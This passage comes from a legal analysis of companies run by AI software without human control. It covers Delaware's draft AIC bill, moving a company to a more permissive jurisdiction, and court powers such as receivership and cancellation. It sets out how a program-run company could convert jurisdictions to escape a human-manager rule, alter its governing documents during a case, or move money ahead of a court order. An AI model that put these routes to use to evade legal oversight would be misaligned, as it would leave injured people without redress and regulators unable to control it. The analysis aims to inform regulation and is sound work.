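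The owner may appeal to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. If the Secretary is also the Administrator, the person who made the decision chairs the body that hears the appeal. The committee's decision is final. The draft also bars appeals against the committee's decisions to admit or reject applicants, whether by rejected founders or by competitors. Constitutional claims could probably still reach a court. Quick, unreviewable suspensions are easy to defend during an experiment, but the reason for shielding admissions from review is less clear.

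Each test can last up to 24 months. The sandbox lasts 30 months from the day the program starts, which can be up to six months after the bill becomes law. The Act expires 36 months after the bill becomes law. If Meyer signs the bill on July 1, 2027 and the program starts on the last permitted day, January 1, 2028, the sandbox and the Act would both end on July 1, 2030. A company that registered in October 2028 would then have less than 24 months for its test.

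The committee's final report is due within six months after the last test ends, so in this example it could arrive as late as January 2031. The decision on whether to extend the Act would then come half a year before legislators received the evidence. Interim reports would help, but the draft makes them optional.

The draft does not require an AIC to dissolve when its test ends. The owner has to stop offering the tested product, but the AIC lasts forever by default. The draft also has no provision for unfinished liquidations and unpaid claims once the statute that created the company has expired, though general rules about expired laws would probably preserve existing claims. It would be safer to dissolve every AIC at the end of its test and to keep the rules on liability and winding up in force until the last claim has expired.

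### The argument over the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue for the AIC. John Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the scheme, and co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez think that a ban would fail and that it is better to "wrap AI in legal form". They say a recognised company gives injured people a defendant with money, and a supervised one leaves a record of what its agent did. They also warn that if the United States doesn't accommodate this kind of commerce, it will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure.

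Their premise about existing law is at least plausible, for the reasons Bayern gave. But the draft leaves the older routes open. P can still form companies A and B as ordinary Delaware LLCs, with no committee, minimum capital or disclosure to customers. A founder who wants to escape control would therefore avoid the sandbox, and the state would learn mostly about well-behaved applicants who wanted the stronger shield or a waiver. That could still be useful, but Delaware would learn little about the companies that critics fear. To reach those companies, it would have to amend the ordinary LLC statute when it adopts the new form.

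The announcement also raises a question about independence, since one of its two authors would oversee the program and the other runs a company that is building it. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that the Department of State declined to say whether it was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements existed. Money is part of the attraction for the state. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission in June that a new kind of entity would be a "huge benefit".

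Legal scholars disagree about whether to go ahead. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that it would be irresponsible for the leading state for company formation to ignore the subject. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia objected that there was no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied, "We're not trying to shield liability", and said the state wanted to define where liability falls. That reply is hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's explanation of why companies would apply. The limits on the owner's liability plainly shield the owner, although the presumptions about knowledge and intent do help to define liability.

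On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Meyer asking for documents on the proposal, its safety assessments and the industry's role in it. TechSpot reports that Comer warned his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter, and no fuller reply is known as of early December.

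The bill still has no sponsor. Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced it, and legislators expect to consider it after they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house to pass. Many of its gaps would be easy to fix before legislators consider it, especially the conflict over the owner's duty to add capital and the missing rule about who controls an owner LLC.

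Other governments may require less. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* describes a Financial Times op-ed in which Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a "non-human corporation" run entirely by AI agents or robots, with no human shareholder, owner or director. If Argentina created this form, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's warning about businesses moving abroad would look more realistic, and a founder who disliked Delaware's committee could incorporate in Argentina instead.

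## Moving a company to a more permissive jurisdiction

A founder who forms a company in Argentina or Delaware doesn't have to do business there. Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the place of formation governs a company's internal organisation wherever the company trades. A state that bans software-run companies may therefore find one trading inside its borders under another state's law.

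### Doing business away from home

Suppose Rosa and Tom had formed Harbor Cart LLC in Delaware and put the cart in Cleveland. Ohio would call it a "foreign" company, the term American states use for companies from other states or countries. The company would have to register in Ohio, name a registered agent there and pay a fee. LoPucki notes that the fee is usually close to the cost of forming a local company, and that companies from Delaware and from abroad face the same requirements.

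Harbor Cart remains a Delaware company after it registers in Ohio. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Foreign limited liability company governing law*, Delaware law still governs its internal affairs, its members' liability for its debts, and the authority of its members and agents. Ohio also may not deny it registration on the ground that Delaware law differs from Ohio law. The Delaware Code's *Law governing* and the California Corporations Code's *Governing law* contain much the same rules.

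The internal affairs rule is convenient because a company that trades in thirty states would otherwise face thirty sets of rules on who can vote or sign. But it covers more than its name suggests. LoPucki points out that the home state's law also determines who may form a company, what they must disclose, whether a human has to take part, and often whether an injured stranger can collect from the owners. It is odd to call that last question internal, since the stranger never agreed to the home state's rules.

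Ohio can still regulate what the company does, for example by setting wage rules and inspecting food. A foreign LLC also may not do anything in Ohio that the state forbids its own LLCs to do.

### Changing the home jurisdiction

An existing company can also change its home, and LoPucki describes four ways to do it:

| Route | What happens | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of assets | The company sells everything to a new company in the destination, then dissolves | Tax, and contracts that the company can't transfer freely |
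| Merger | The company merges into a new company in the destination | Both places must allow it |
| Conversion | The company files papers and becomes a company of the destination | Both places must allow it |
| Domestication, as Delaware and Nevada use the word | A company from outside the US adds a Delaware or Nevada registration and can keep the old one | Not open to American companies |

None of these requires moving machines or employees. Tesla became a Texas corporation by conversion in June 2024 without moving its factories.

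Conversion would be easy for P's company A, whose only member is company B. Suppose A's home state passes a law on February 1, 2028, requiring every LLC to have a human manager from July 1.

1. The program has A adopt a plan to become a Delaware LLC.
2. B approves the plan as A's only member. The program runs B too, so this is a formality.
3. A pays a filing service to send the papers to both states.
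4. A becomes a Delaware LLC. It is still the same legal person, so it keeps its $40,000, its debts and any lawsuits against it.

The new law doesn't apply to company A on July 1. The old state can make A pay its taxes before it leaves, and can still hold A answerable in its courts for earlier debts. It can also regulate any business A still does there, but it can no longer decide who must manage A.

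The legislature's mistake was to give five months' notice. It could have barred companies without a human manager from converting or merging, with immediate effect. A could still sell its assets to a new Delaware company. If A sold them too cheaply and left its creditors unpaid, the creditors could ask a court to undo the sale, but a sale at a fair price would probably stand. (Delaware's draft bill has no provision for an AIC to merge or convert, so an AIC that wanted to leave would also have to sell its assets.)

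LoPucki checked eight jurisdictions outside the United States and found that six let companies both enter and leave by at least one route. China and Japan allowed neither. He infers that most of the world probably makes such moves easy, but eight jurisdictions are a small sample for that conclusion. Some of the details have also changed; Britain, for instance, left the EU's system for cross-border mergers at the end of 2020.

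The same survey also shows that a company able to move may have fewer suitable destinations than it seems. None of the eight jurisdictions allowed a company without members, and six required a human to hold some position in the company. LoPucki thinks only the Swiss and Chinese rules gave that human any real independence.

### Why LoPucki expects bans to fail

LoPucki argues that competition between governments makes a ban on algorithmic control self-defeating. The argument has five premises:

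1. Governments earn money from the companies they charter and want more of it.
2. Founders prefer laws that restrict them less.
3. A company can change its home cheaply without moving its business.
4. Other jurisdictions accept the home jurisdiction's rules about who may run the company.
5. Some jurisdiction will always allow software to be in control.

If all five are true, a state that bans algorithmic control loses fees to a more permissive state, and software-run companies keep operating under the permissive state's law. The ban would not work until nearly every jurisdiction had adopted it. LoPucki predicts instead that "the race will be to no meaningful regulation at all".

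The first two premises are empirical claims about what governments and founders want, and the fifth is a prediction. The third can mostly be checked by reading statutes, and LoPucki's survey supports it fairly well. The fourth describes a legal choice that a legislature can change.

Delaware earns a lot from chartering companies, so it has a strong reason to compete for them. Quinn puts the number of businesses registered there at nearly 2.3 million, more than two for every resident. Most other states earn far less from chartering companies and have less reason to compete.

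The second premise is too broad, because founders care about some restrictions much more than others. Many object to having to name a company's owners, but almost none would now mind a rule that a human must be able to overrule the software. Delaware could therefore adopt the second rule and lose very little money. LoPucki's argument explains resistance to ownership registers better than it explains resistance to a ban on algorithmic control.

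LoPucki wrote that disclosure of beneficial owners was not a viable reform, and cited an estimate that a 2016 bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. Contrary to LoPucki's expectation, Congress later passed the Corporate Transparency Act, but the Treasury then exempted American companies, which largely produced the result LoPucki had predicted.

After EU court rulings let British companies operate freely in Germany, they soon made up more than ten percent of new companies there, according to research that LoPucki quotes. British law required almost no starting capital, while a German limited company (GmbH) needed €25,000. This competition led Germany to weaken its capital rule, which many founders disliked, by introducing a version of the GmbH in 2008 that needs only €1. Germany kept its requirement that managing directors be human, which few founders minded.

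Legislatures also sometimes restrict companies despite the competition for charters. In May 2026 Hawaii's governor signed the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026), which declares that creating a company is "a privilege granted by the State, not a natural right". But Hawaii sells few charters to outsiders, so it had little of that business to lose.

### The reply from DAO law

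Several states have passed special statutes to attract DAOs, but Blaszczyk argues in *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations and Regulatory Competition* that this is not the race to the bottom LoPucki predicted. Ordinary LLC law is already about as permissive as company law can be, and the special statutes mostly add requirements. By Blaszczyk's account, Wyoming's statute even dissolves a DAO LLC that is no longer under the control of at least one natural person. If that reading is right, P could not keep company A as a Wyoming DAO after leaving, even if the program could update its own code.

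Blaszczyk adds that challengers seldom displace Delaware, because companies trust its courts and legislature, and that DAOs differ too much for one special legal form to suit them all. Some organisers also prefer not to form a legal entity. MakerDAO, a large cryptocurrency project, told an American court in a patent case that its decentralisation was its "strongest moat against regulatory oversight". That strategy is risky, as shown in June 2023 when a federal court granted a default judgment against Ooki DAO, which had never formed a company.

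The evidence on where DAOs register is thin but mostly supports Blaszczyk. Wyoming had attracted several hundred DAO LLCs by the time the article appeared in 2024. The tracking site DeepDAO listed over 19,000 DAOs in October 2023, with more than $17 billion between them, so even 500 Wyoming companies would be under 3 percent of the total. Many of the rest had probably not registered anywhere. Several prominent projects chose ordinary Delaware LLCs, and another, Dash, combined a Delaware corporation with a New Zealand trust. Blaszczyk accepts that a quantitative study is still needed.

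The reply succeeds against the prediction about DAO statutes, but it should not reassure anyone who wants to keep software from running companies. If ordinary LLCs already permit algorithmic control, as Bayern argued, software can run companies without jurisdictions competing to loosen their laws. Blaszczyk in effect agrees with LoPucki that the law ends up permitting such control, but thinks it has done so for some time.

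Competition from other jurisdictions can also change Delaware's law without displacing Delaware as the leading place to incorporate. After Tesla left and other companies threatened to follow, Delaware amended its corporation statute in March 2025 to give controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. Large companies had asked for that change, but it's hard to imagine them making the same effort for companies with no human in charge.

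### What an American host state can do

A state that can't stop P from forming a company elsewhere could still refuse to accept the home state's rules, which is LoPucki's fourth premise.

Ohio could start by refusing to register AI-run companies formed in more permissive jurisdictions. Its statute currently forbids refusing a company because the company law where it was formed differs from Ohio's, but the legislature could add an exception. Tennessee already refuses to register DAOs based outside the United States.

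The US Constitution lets a state exclude an out-of-state company from local business, but not from trade between states. The Privileges and Immunities Clause, which protects citizens of one state when they visit another, does not cover companies. But in *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), the US Supreme Court held that Mississippi could not close its courts to a Tennessee cotton merchant merely because the merchant had not registered there. Ohio could therefore stop an out-of-state company run by software from opening a café in Cleveland, but probably could not stop a software-run storage broker in Delaware from selling to Ohioans online. This leaves a large gap in state control, because online businesses are the easiest kind for software to run.

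A host state could also apply its own company law. California already applies parts of its corporation statute to outside corporations that do most of their business there. LoPucki considers such rules useless against algorithmic entities because they govern relations between directors and shareholders, who would be nominees. This objection is right about the existing rules, but it would not apply to a rule requiring human control.

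It would have a constitutional problem, though. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires states to follow the internal affairs rule, and it refused to apply California's statute to a Delaware corporation. The US Supreme Court has come close to saying the same but has not. If Ohio decided that a company had no valid manager and Delaware decided that it did, a judge might well see the conflict that the rule is supposed to prevent.

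Regulating the activity is safer. Ohio could require that a named human be able to stop the software running any shop in the state, whether a local or an outside company operates it. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all of the state's pork comes from elsewhere. States may also attach conditions to registration. The same year, in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern*, the court allowed Pennsylvania to require companies that register there to accept lawsuits in its courts over events anywhere.

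Congress could do more than any state. A federal rule requiring every company in interstate commerce to have a human who can overrule its software would remove the advantage of moving from one state to another. P could still go abroad, and no treaty requires human control of companies, but international pressure can work without a treaty. The two most receptive jurisdictions in LoPucki's survey were the Cayman Islands and the United Arab Emirates. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put the Cayman Islands on its list for increased monitoring in 2021 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022. Both tightened their rules and came off the list within about three years.

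### Recognition in the European Union

EU countries have less freedom than American states to turn away each other's companies. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple formed a British company with £100 of capital and wanted to run its whole business in Denmark, openly intending to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner. Denmark refused to register a branch, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the refusal breached the freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state.

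*Überseering* (2002) concerned Germany's "real seat" rule, which required a company run from Germany to be a German company. Two Germans had bought a Dutch company that was suing a builder over defective work in Düsseldorf. The German courts decided that the company could not sue because it had moved its centre of management to Germany without reincorporating there. The Court of Justice held that Germany had to accept the company's Dutch legal personality.

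In *Polbud* (2017), a Polish company wanted to become a Luxembourg one, but Poland insisted that it go into liquidation first. The court ruled that Poland could not demand liquidation, and that a company may change its governing law even if its actual business stays where it is, provided it meets the destination country's requirements.

An EU member state may restrict a company from elsewhere in the EU if the restriction treats everyone equally, serves an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. A duty to name a human who can stop the software might pass this test, but a blanket refusal to recognise companies without a human director probably would not. LoPucki, who wrote before he could take account of *Polbud*, therefore went a little too far in concluding that an EU business is subject only to the company law of the place where it incorporates.

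A 2019 directive also requires officials in the country a company is leaving to check the planned conversion and block it if the purpose is abusive, fraudulent or criminal. Creditors with earlier claims can still sue the company there for two years after the move.

Germany still applies the real seat rule to companies from outside the EU, unless a treaty protects them. In 2008 its Federal Court of Justice treated a Swiss company run from Germany as a partnership, which exposes the members to personal liability. LoPucki reads a 1954 treaty as giving American companies essentially the same rights as EU companies.

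The real seat rule would deter a human founder from running a Cayman company from Munich, but it might have little effect on a pair like A and B. If a German court ignored a Cayman company's separate personality, the liability would fall on its owner, another Cayman company. The court would also have to find the company's seat, which is normally the place where managers turn their main decisions into daily business. A company run by a program on rented servers in three countries may not have such a place. A company could also avoid the rule by moving its registration to an EU country first.

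### A Delaware company in Ohio

Suppose Dana forms Kestrel Snacks LLC in Delaware and is its only member. The operating agreement names an AI program as manager and says that the company will act as the program decides. Kestrel puts forty vending machines in Columbus, Ohio, rents a storeroom and hires two people to restock them. One machine falls on a customer. Suppose also that Ohio has enacted HB 469 as introduced, which voids any appointment of an AI system as a manager.

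| Question | Governing law | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does Kestrel exist, and who owns it? | Delaware | It exists, and Dana owns it |
| Must Ohio register it? | Ohio | Yes, despite the differences in company law |
| May the program manage it? | Disputed | See below |
| Who has authority to sign the lease? | Delaware | Whoever the operating agreement authorises |
| What wages and safety rules apply? | Ohio, plus federal law | The same as for any employer |
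| Does Kestrel owe the customer damages? | Ohio | Yes, if it was at fault |
| Must Dana pay Kestrel's debts as its member? | Delaware | Ordinarily not |
| Must Dana pay for Dana's own carelessness? | Ohio | Yes |
| Who may sue on Kestrel's behalf? | Delaware, with Ohio law for parts of the case | Ordinarily Dana |
| Who can dissolve Kestrel? | Delaware | A Delaware court, while Ohio can only stop its business in Ohio |

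Ohio would have two statutes that support different answers to the disputed question. The bill covers managers in any "corporation, partnership, or other legal entity", without limiting this to Ohio companies. The Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* uses the same phrase. Ohio's LLC statute also subjects registered foreign companies to restrictions "now or later imposed" on local ones.

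But that clause applies only where the LLC statute doesn't provide otherwise, and the statute provides that Delaware law governs internal affairs, which clearly include choosing a manager. The Ohio bill also overrides "any other law to the contrary" when it declares AI nonsentient, but its section on managers omits those words. Kestrel probably has the better argument, though an Ohio judge could reasonably disagree. Legislators could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill stating whether it applies to foreign companies.

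Even if Ohio won, little would change, because the appointment would be void in Ohio but presumably still valid in Delaware, and the operating agreement would still require Kestrel to follow the program. The bill's broad definition of an AI system's "owner" is more useful to the injured customer. Delaware law protects Dana only from liability as a member of Kestrel, so a court could still hold Dana liable as the program's owner if Dana deployed it.

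The answers would be less certain if Kestrel were an AIC under Delaware's draft bill. The draft applies Delaware law to the owner's liability for the company's debts, but accepts that another state's law may govern injuries under ordinary choice-of-law principles. The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, reports that scholars have begun to ask whether courts in other states would respect the AIC's liability shield when one of their own residents sues. Ohio's statute protects the liability shield of foreign LLCs, but an AIC is arguably not an LLC. The draft would let Delaware's committee negotiate agreements with regulators in other states about where AICs may operate, but those agreements would not bind the customer or an Ohio judge.

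## Court powers over a company that software already runs

A company run by software is still subject to the powers courts have over every other company. Most of those powers depend on a human to bring the case or carry out the order. Ordinarily, only a court in Delaware can dissolve Kestrel Snacks LLC, which Dana formed there, or company A once it has moved there. No court is known to have used any of these powers against a company with no human controller, so any prediction about company A rests on the statutes and on cases about companies that people ran.

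The table compares A with Harbor Cart LLC, on the assumption that Rosa and Tom also formed theirs in Delaware:

| Power | Who can use it | Ground | Harbor Cart LLC | Company A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for unpaid tax | The state, automatically | Tax three years overdue | Rosa or Tom can pay | The program can pay |
| Dissolution by a court | A member or manager | Business can't practicably follow the operating agreement | Tom can apply | Only company B can apply, and the program runs B |
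| Cancellation for abuse | Attorney general | Abuse or misuse of the company's powers | Available | Available but untested |
| Involuntary bankruptcy | Creditors | Company isn't paying its debts | Available | Available |
| UK public-interest winding up | A government minister | Public interest | Needs a sufficient UK connection | Needs a sufficient UK connection |

### Missed filings

A Delaware LLC owes the state $400 a year. Suppose A's program misses its first payment, due on June 1, 2029. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, A loses its good standing and owes a $200 penalty plus interest of 1.5 percent a month. It can't sue in Delaware's courts until it pays, although its contracts stay valid and it can still defend itself there. From September 1, the attorney general can ask for an order that stops A from doing business anywhere. If A still hasn't paid by June 1,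 2032, the state cancels its certificate of formation, the document that created the company.

While the tax is overdue, the state also refuses almost all of A's other filings, so A could not convert into a company of another state until it paid.

Rules like these catch neglected companies much better than dangerous ones. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the LLCs behind Backpage, a classified advertising site whose listings included sexual services, stayed in good standing by paying what was then a $300 annual fee. A program could presumably pay on time at least as reliably. The rules are still useful if the program breaks down or runs out of money, because the company might otherwise stay open indefinitely.

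Cancellation for unpaid tax is also easy to reverse. Someone authorized by the company can revive it by paying a $180 fee and the arrears, and the revival validates everything the company did while it was cancelled.

### Applications by owners and creditors

Tom could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve Harbor Cart LLC if he and Rosa were deadlocked, though Bayern notes that judges rarely grant such requests. Company A has nobody in Tom's position, because its only member is B and its program is not legally a manager, since a manager has to be a person.

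The court may be able to go beyond the statute. In *In re Carlisle Etcetera LLC* (2015), a Chancery judge let a company that had received a member's interest seek dissolution, although the statute did not list it as an eligible applicant. The judge relied on the court's general power to do justice between the parties. But that company had an investment trapped in the LLC, and an ordinary creditor or a worried neighbour has a much weaker claim to the same treatment.

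Dissolution could also leave the program in charge of the winding up, because the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* ordinarily gives that job to the managers or members, which for A means company B. A creditor can ask for a receiver once the company has filed a certificate of cancellation, but the program could delay that filing by not finishing the winding up. The Delaware Code's *Execution, amendment or cancellation by judicial order* (2023) lets the court have the Secretary of State record a certificate that nobody will sign, but this doesn't help a creditor until the winding up is complete.

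Unpaid creditors would probably do better in federal bankruptcy court. Three creditors with undisputed, unsecured claims totaling at least $21,050 can force a company into bankruptcy if it generally isn't paying its debts, and one is enough if the company has fewer than twelve creditors. A trustee then takes charge of the property, and none of this requires the company to have an owner. The bankruptcy rules let the court designate an officer, or another person in control, to perform the debtor's duties, but A has no such person. Creditors also can't force a harmful company into bankruptcy if it pays its bills.

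### Cancellation by the attorney general

The Delaware Code's *Judicial cancellation of certificate of formation; proceedings* (2026) lets the state's attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate for "abuse or misuse" of its powers, privileges or existence. The court can then appoint a receiver to wind up the company. A similar rule in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* covers corporations and adds nonuse as a ground, which the state can't invoke in a corporation's first two years. The attorney general's power is the most promising one against company A, because it requires neither an owner's complaint nor an unpaid debt.

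The LLC power dates only from July 2018. The state first used it against four Backpage companies, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Backpage.com to Lose Delaware LLC Formations* (2019). Backpage had already pleaded guilty and stopped operating, and it agreed to the order. In October 2020, the court dissolved four LLCs and two corporations that Paul Manafort and Richard Gates had used to launder $75 million. The department's *DOJ secures Manafort and Gates-connected entity dissolutions* (2020) reports that neither man answered the complaint in more than thirteen months, so the state won by default. The state could also win by default against company A if A's program could not hire a lawyer.

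Both cases came with guilty pleas that made the abuse easy to prove. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a set of teaching materials, describes cancellation as a rare remedy for severe and continual crimes. If A merely stored files and paid its taxes, the attorney general would have to argue that running a company without a human is itself an abuse. The circular ownership would help, since it looks like a device for avoiding the rule that an LLC needs a member. A's lawyer would reply that the statute gives maximum effect to freedom of contract and never requires a human. A judge could go either way, but would probably want some evidence of harm before ending a solvent company. A legislature could remove the doubt by listing the lack of any human able to overrule the software as a ground for cancellation. (The Delaware General Assembly draft gives officials faster powers, but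 only over AICs.)

The state also has to find out what is running the company. Bayern points out that people who expected a challenge could rewrite their operating agreement for the duration of the case, or lie about it. Company A's program might do the same, so the attorney general should ask the court at the outset to forbid changes.

### Winding up in the public interest

In the UK, the Secretary of State can petition the court to wind up a company when an official investigation suggests that this would serve the public interest. The court must then decide whether winding it up is just and equitable. The company need not be insolvent or have committed a crime. In 2015 the High Court wound up PAG Management Services, which had sold landlords a scheme for avoiding tax on empty buildings by putting companies into liquidation. The judge objected that the scheme misused the liquidation process.

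That reasoning would extend fairly easily to a company structured to avoid the rule requiring a human director. It fits Stowe Storage Ltd less well because Nina is a director, but investigators could examine whether she did the job. English courts can also wind up foreign companies that have a sufficient connection with the country. A Delaware LLC with British customers and a London bank account could therefore lose its British assets even if Delaware took no action.

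The UK procedure also covers the time between the petition and the hearing, when a program could do a lot of damage. The court can appoint a provisional liquidator, and once it makes a winding-up order, any payments the company made after the petition are void unless the court approves them.

### How a receiver takes over from a program

A receiver is someone a court appoints to take charge of a company's property, and often its business as well. Normally the receiver can go to the office, show the managers the order and start giving instructions to the staff. Company A has no office or staff, so the receiver has to work through the businesses that the program depends on. No published case gives a procedure for this, but receivers of ordinary online businesses do much the same work. If the court appointed a receiver called Imani, the takeover might go like this:

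1. The order states that the program's decisions no longer bind A. Without this, the operating agreement would arguably still require A to follow them.
2. The bank freezes A's account and gives Imani control of it.
3. The bank statements show whom A has been paying, including its web host, its registered agent and perhaps a lawyer.
4. The web host copies the servers and logs before anyone switches anything off, because the logs may be the only record of A's customers and debts.
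5. Imani resets the passwords, cancels the program's payment cards and tells customers where to send money.
6. Imani decides whether to keep the program running. Customers may need it to retrieve their files, so Imani could leave it on without any power to spend, much as a receiver keeps useful employees.

A court order should reach the company's bank and the provider hosting the software before it reaches the program, which could otherwise move the money first. American courts can freeze assets without advance notice if the applicant shows a good enough reason.

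A court backs its orders with contempt, which means fines or jail for people who disobey. If Dana refused to hand over the passwords to Kestrel's accounts, Dana could go to jail until they appeared. Nina could face the same threat, but she may never have had the passwords. At company A the court can only put pressure on outsiders. An American injunction also binds people who know about it and actively help the company to disobey, so a host with a copy of the order can't safely go on selling computing time to the program. (Hosts abroad and wallets that only a program can open are harder to deal with.)

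English law gives liquidators fairly good ways to get information. Current and former officers must cooperate with a liquidator, as must recent employees and anyone who helped form the company in the previous year. P would therefore have to cooperate if Stowe Storage failed within a year of its formation. If it failed later, the liquidator could ask the court to summon P for questioning, because the court can summon anyone who may know about the company's affairs.

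Much of this work would be unnecessary if the company had kept a handover file. A statute could require every software-run company to give its registered agent an up-to-date list of its accounts and hosts, and a tested way to suspend the program. A dishonest founder would ignore the rule, but the missing papers would at least be a simple ground for cancellation.

### What the company loses and who gets paid

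Dissolution alone takes away less than most people would expect:

| Stage of a Delaware LLC | Can it sue? | Are its new contracts valid? | Can it return to normal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax overdue | Not in Delaware | Yes | Yes, by paying |
| Dissolved and winding up | Yes | Yes, if the winding up needs them | Often, by revoking the dissolution |
| Cancelled for unpaid tax | No | Doubtful, unless it revives | Yes, through revival |
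| Cancelled for abuse | Only through a receiver | Only if a receiver makes them | The revival section doesn't cover it |

Cancellation for abuse is therefore much harder to reverse than cancellation for unpaid tax. A court-ordered dissolution is also hard to reverse, because the statute lets a company revoke most other kinds of dissolution but not that one. A dissolved corporation continues to exist for at least three years to sue, answer lawsuits and sell its property, but not to carry on its business.

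Banks and lenders often ask for a certificate of good standing, which Delaware won't issue to a company with overdue taxes. No Delaware rule automatically closes the company's bank account, but a bank that learns of a cancellation will usually stop taking instructions from whoever gave them before.

Innocent creditors keep their claims, and the company must pay them before its owners. Suppose Imani has $36,000 left after expenses, and A owes $15,000 to its web host and $45,000 to a customer whose files it lost. If neither debt is secured, each creditor receives 60 percent, which is $9,000 for the host and $27,000 for the customer. They would get the same from a company with human owners. The two companies differ when money is left over after creditors are paid, because A has no human owner to receive it.

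Cancelling a company too early can hurt the people the state means to protect. In the Backpage case, federal prosecutors asked Delaware to wait until the criminal cases and related third-party claims were over, and the order did not take effect until 31 days after they ended. Imani would also want to collect the debts owed to A and settle its contracts before the company disappeared.

People who discover their losses late are in a worse position, because courts are reluctant to reopen a dissolution once the LLC has properly set money aside for future claims. The LLC must provide for claims that, based on what it knows, are likely to emerge within ten years. After a trial over *In re Reinz Wisconsin Gasket, LLC*, the Court of Chancery found in April 2026 that the company had followed the rules, and the court left the cancellation in place, according to Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Declines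 to Nullify LLC Certificate of Cancellation* (2026). This reluctance is a good reason not to let a program estimate the future claims against its own company.

If Rosa knowingly signed an order for a company that had already been cancelled, the supplier could often hold Rosa personally liable. If a program placed the order, the supplier would instead have to claim against whatever property A left behind.

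### Crimes without a guilty mind

A company can commit a crime, but most serious crimes require intent or knowledge, and the law normally treats a human's intent or knowledge as the company's. In US federal law, a company is guilty if an employee or agent commits the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally attributed to a company the guilt of its "directing mind", and a 2023 statute added senior managers for economic crimes. A program is neither an agent nor a manager in the legal sense, so if it commits fraud on its own, there may be nobody whose intent prosecutors can attribute to the company.

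The gap does not cover offences that require no intent, which include many involving pollution and unsafe food. A would also be guilty if a courier knowingly smuggled goods for it, because the courier would be A's agent even though a program did the hiring.

*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) is a useful analogy for civil cases. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what one side had known about the mistake, so it looked at what the programmer had known. That works for a program with fixed rules, but P's state of mind in 2027 is little evidence of what a general-purpose AI agent would decide in 2031. A legislature that wants courts to be able to convict companies like A would have to provide its own rule for attributing knowledge, as Delaware's draft does for AICs.

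After a conviction, a court can fine the company or put it on probation with conditions, which could include a human monitor. If an organisation operated mainly for criminal purposes, the federal sentencing guidelines call for a fine large enough to take all its net assets. Such a fine would hurt A as much as it would a company with shareholders.

### Looking for somebody else to pay

When a company can't pay, its victims may ask the court to pierce the veil. American courts generally require proof that the owner dominated the company and used it to commit a fraud or serious injustice. They look at whether the company had enough capital and kept its own records, and whether the owner drained its money. English courts are stricter. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), they have pierced the veil only when somebody uses a company they control to evade an existing legal duty.

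The doctrine of veil piercing assumes that a richer person stands behind the company. Dana fits that assumption. But company B stands behind company A, and A stands behind B, so a customer who pierced every veil would still not reach a human.

Piercing sideways, to reach the assets of sister companies, might be more useful. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court dismissed the victim's claim against the owner as pleaded, but recognised that a victim might reach the assets of the whole group if the companies operated as one business. LoPucki accepts that when one human controls several copies of a company, a court has grounds to disregard their separateness. He thinks software avoids this because each copy can have its own controller. But ten companies that run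 identical programs and share their money resemble Carlton's, and a court could reasonably treat them as one business.

Courts can also hold someone liable who isn't formally an owner. In *Freeman v. Complex Computing* (1997), a federal appeals court treated a man who owned no shares as the "equitable owner" of a company because he controlled it and took most of its benefits. The case would be a good precedent against P if P had kept adjusting the program and collecting the profits, but it does not help against a founder who has really left.

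Software could also set up the new company itself. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes a hypothetical human-controlled company, Parent, Inc., whose AI tool looks for gaps in existing patents. The tool moves its discoveries into a new company, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical diagnostic software. According to the article, courts already have two doctrines for such opportunism, veil piercing and successor liability, under which a predecessor can be liable for what its successor does. The tool is still Parent's property, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis could sue a solvent company. That makes Orphan, Inc. an easier case than company A, although the patient would have to show why Parent should pay for something it may not have known about.

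**Founders.** P remains liable for P's own carelessness, whatever form the company takes. LoPucki reports that most commentators expect an "accountability gap", because nobody can predict everything an intelligent program will do. But P can be liable without having predicted the particular harm. A jury could find that releasing a program with money and no off switch was careless in itself, since anyone can foresee that somebody might need to stop it. Since January 2026, people in California who developed, modified or used an AI system that caused harm can't defend themselves by saying that the AI acted autonomously.

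LoPucki's use of a founding company that dissolves might protect P from claims about later failing to supervise A. It shouldn't protect P from a claim about building and releasing the program, because P did that personally. The bigger practical problems are that P may have no money, be dead, or have left so long ago that the time limit for suing has passed.

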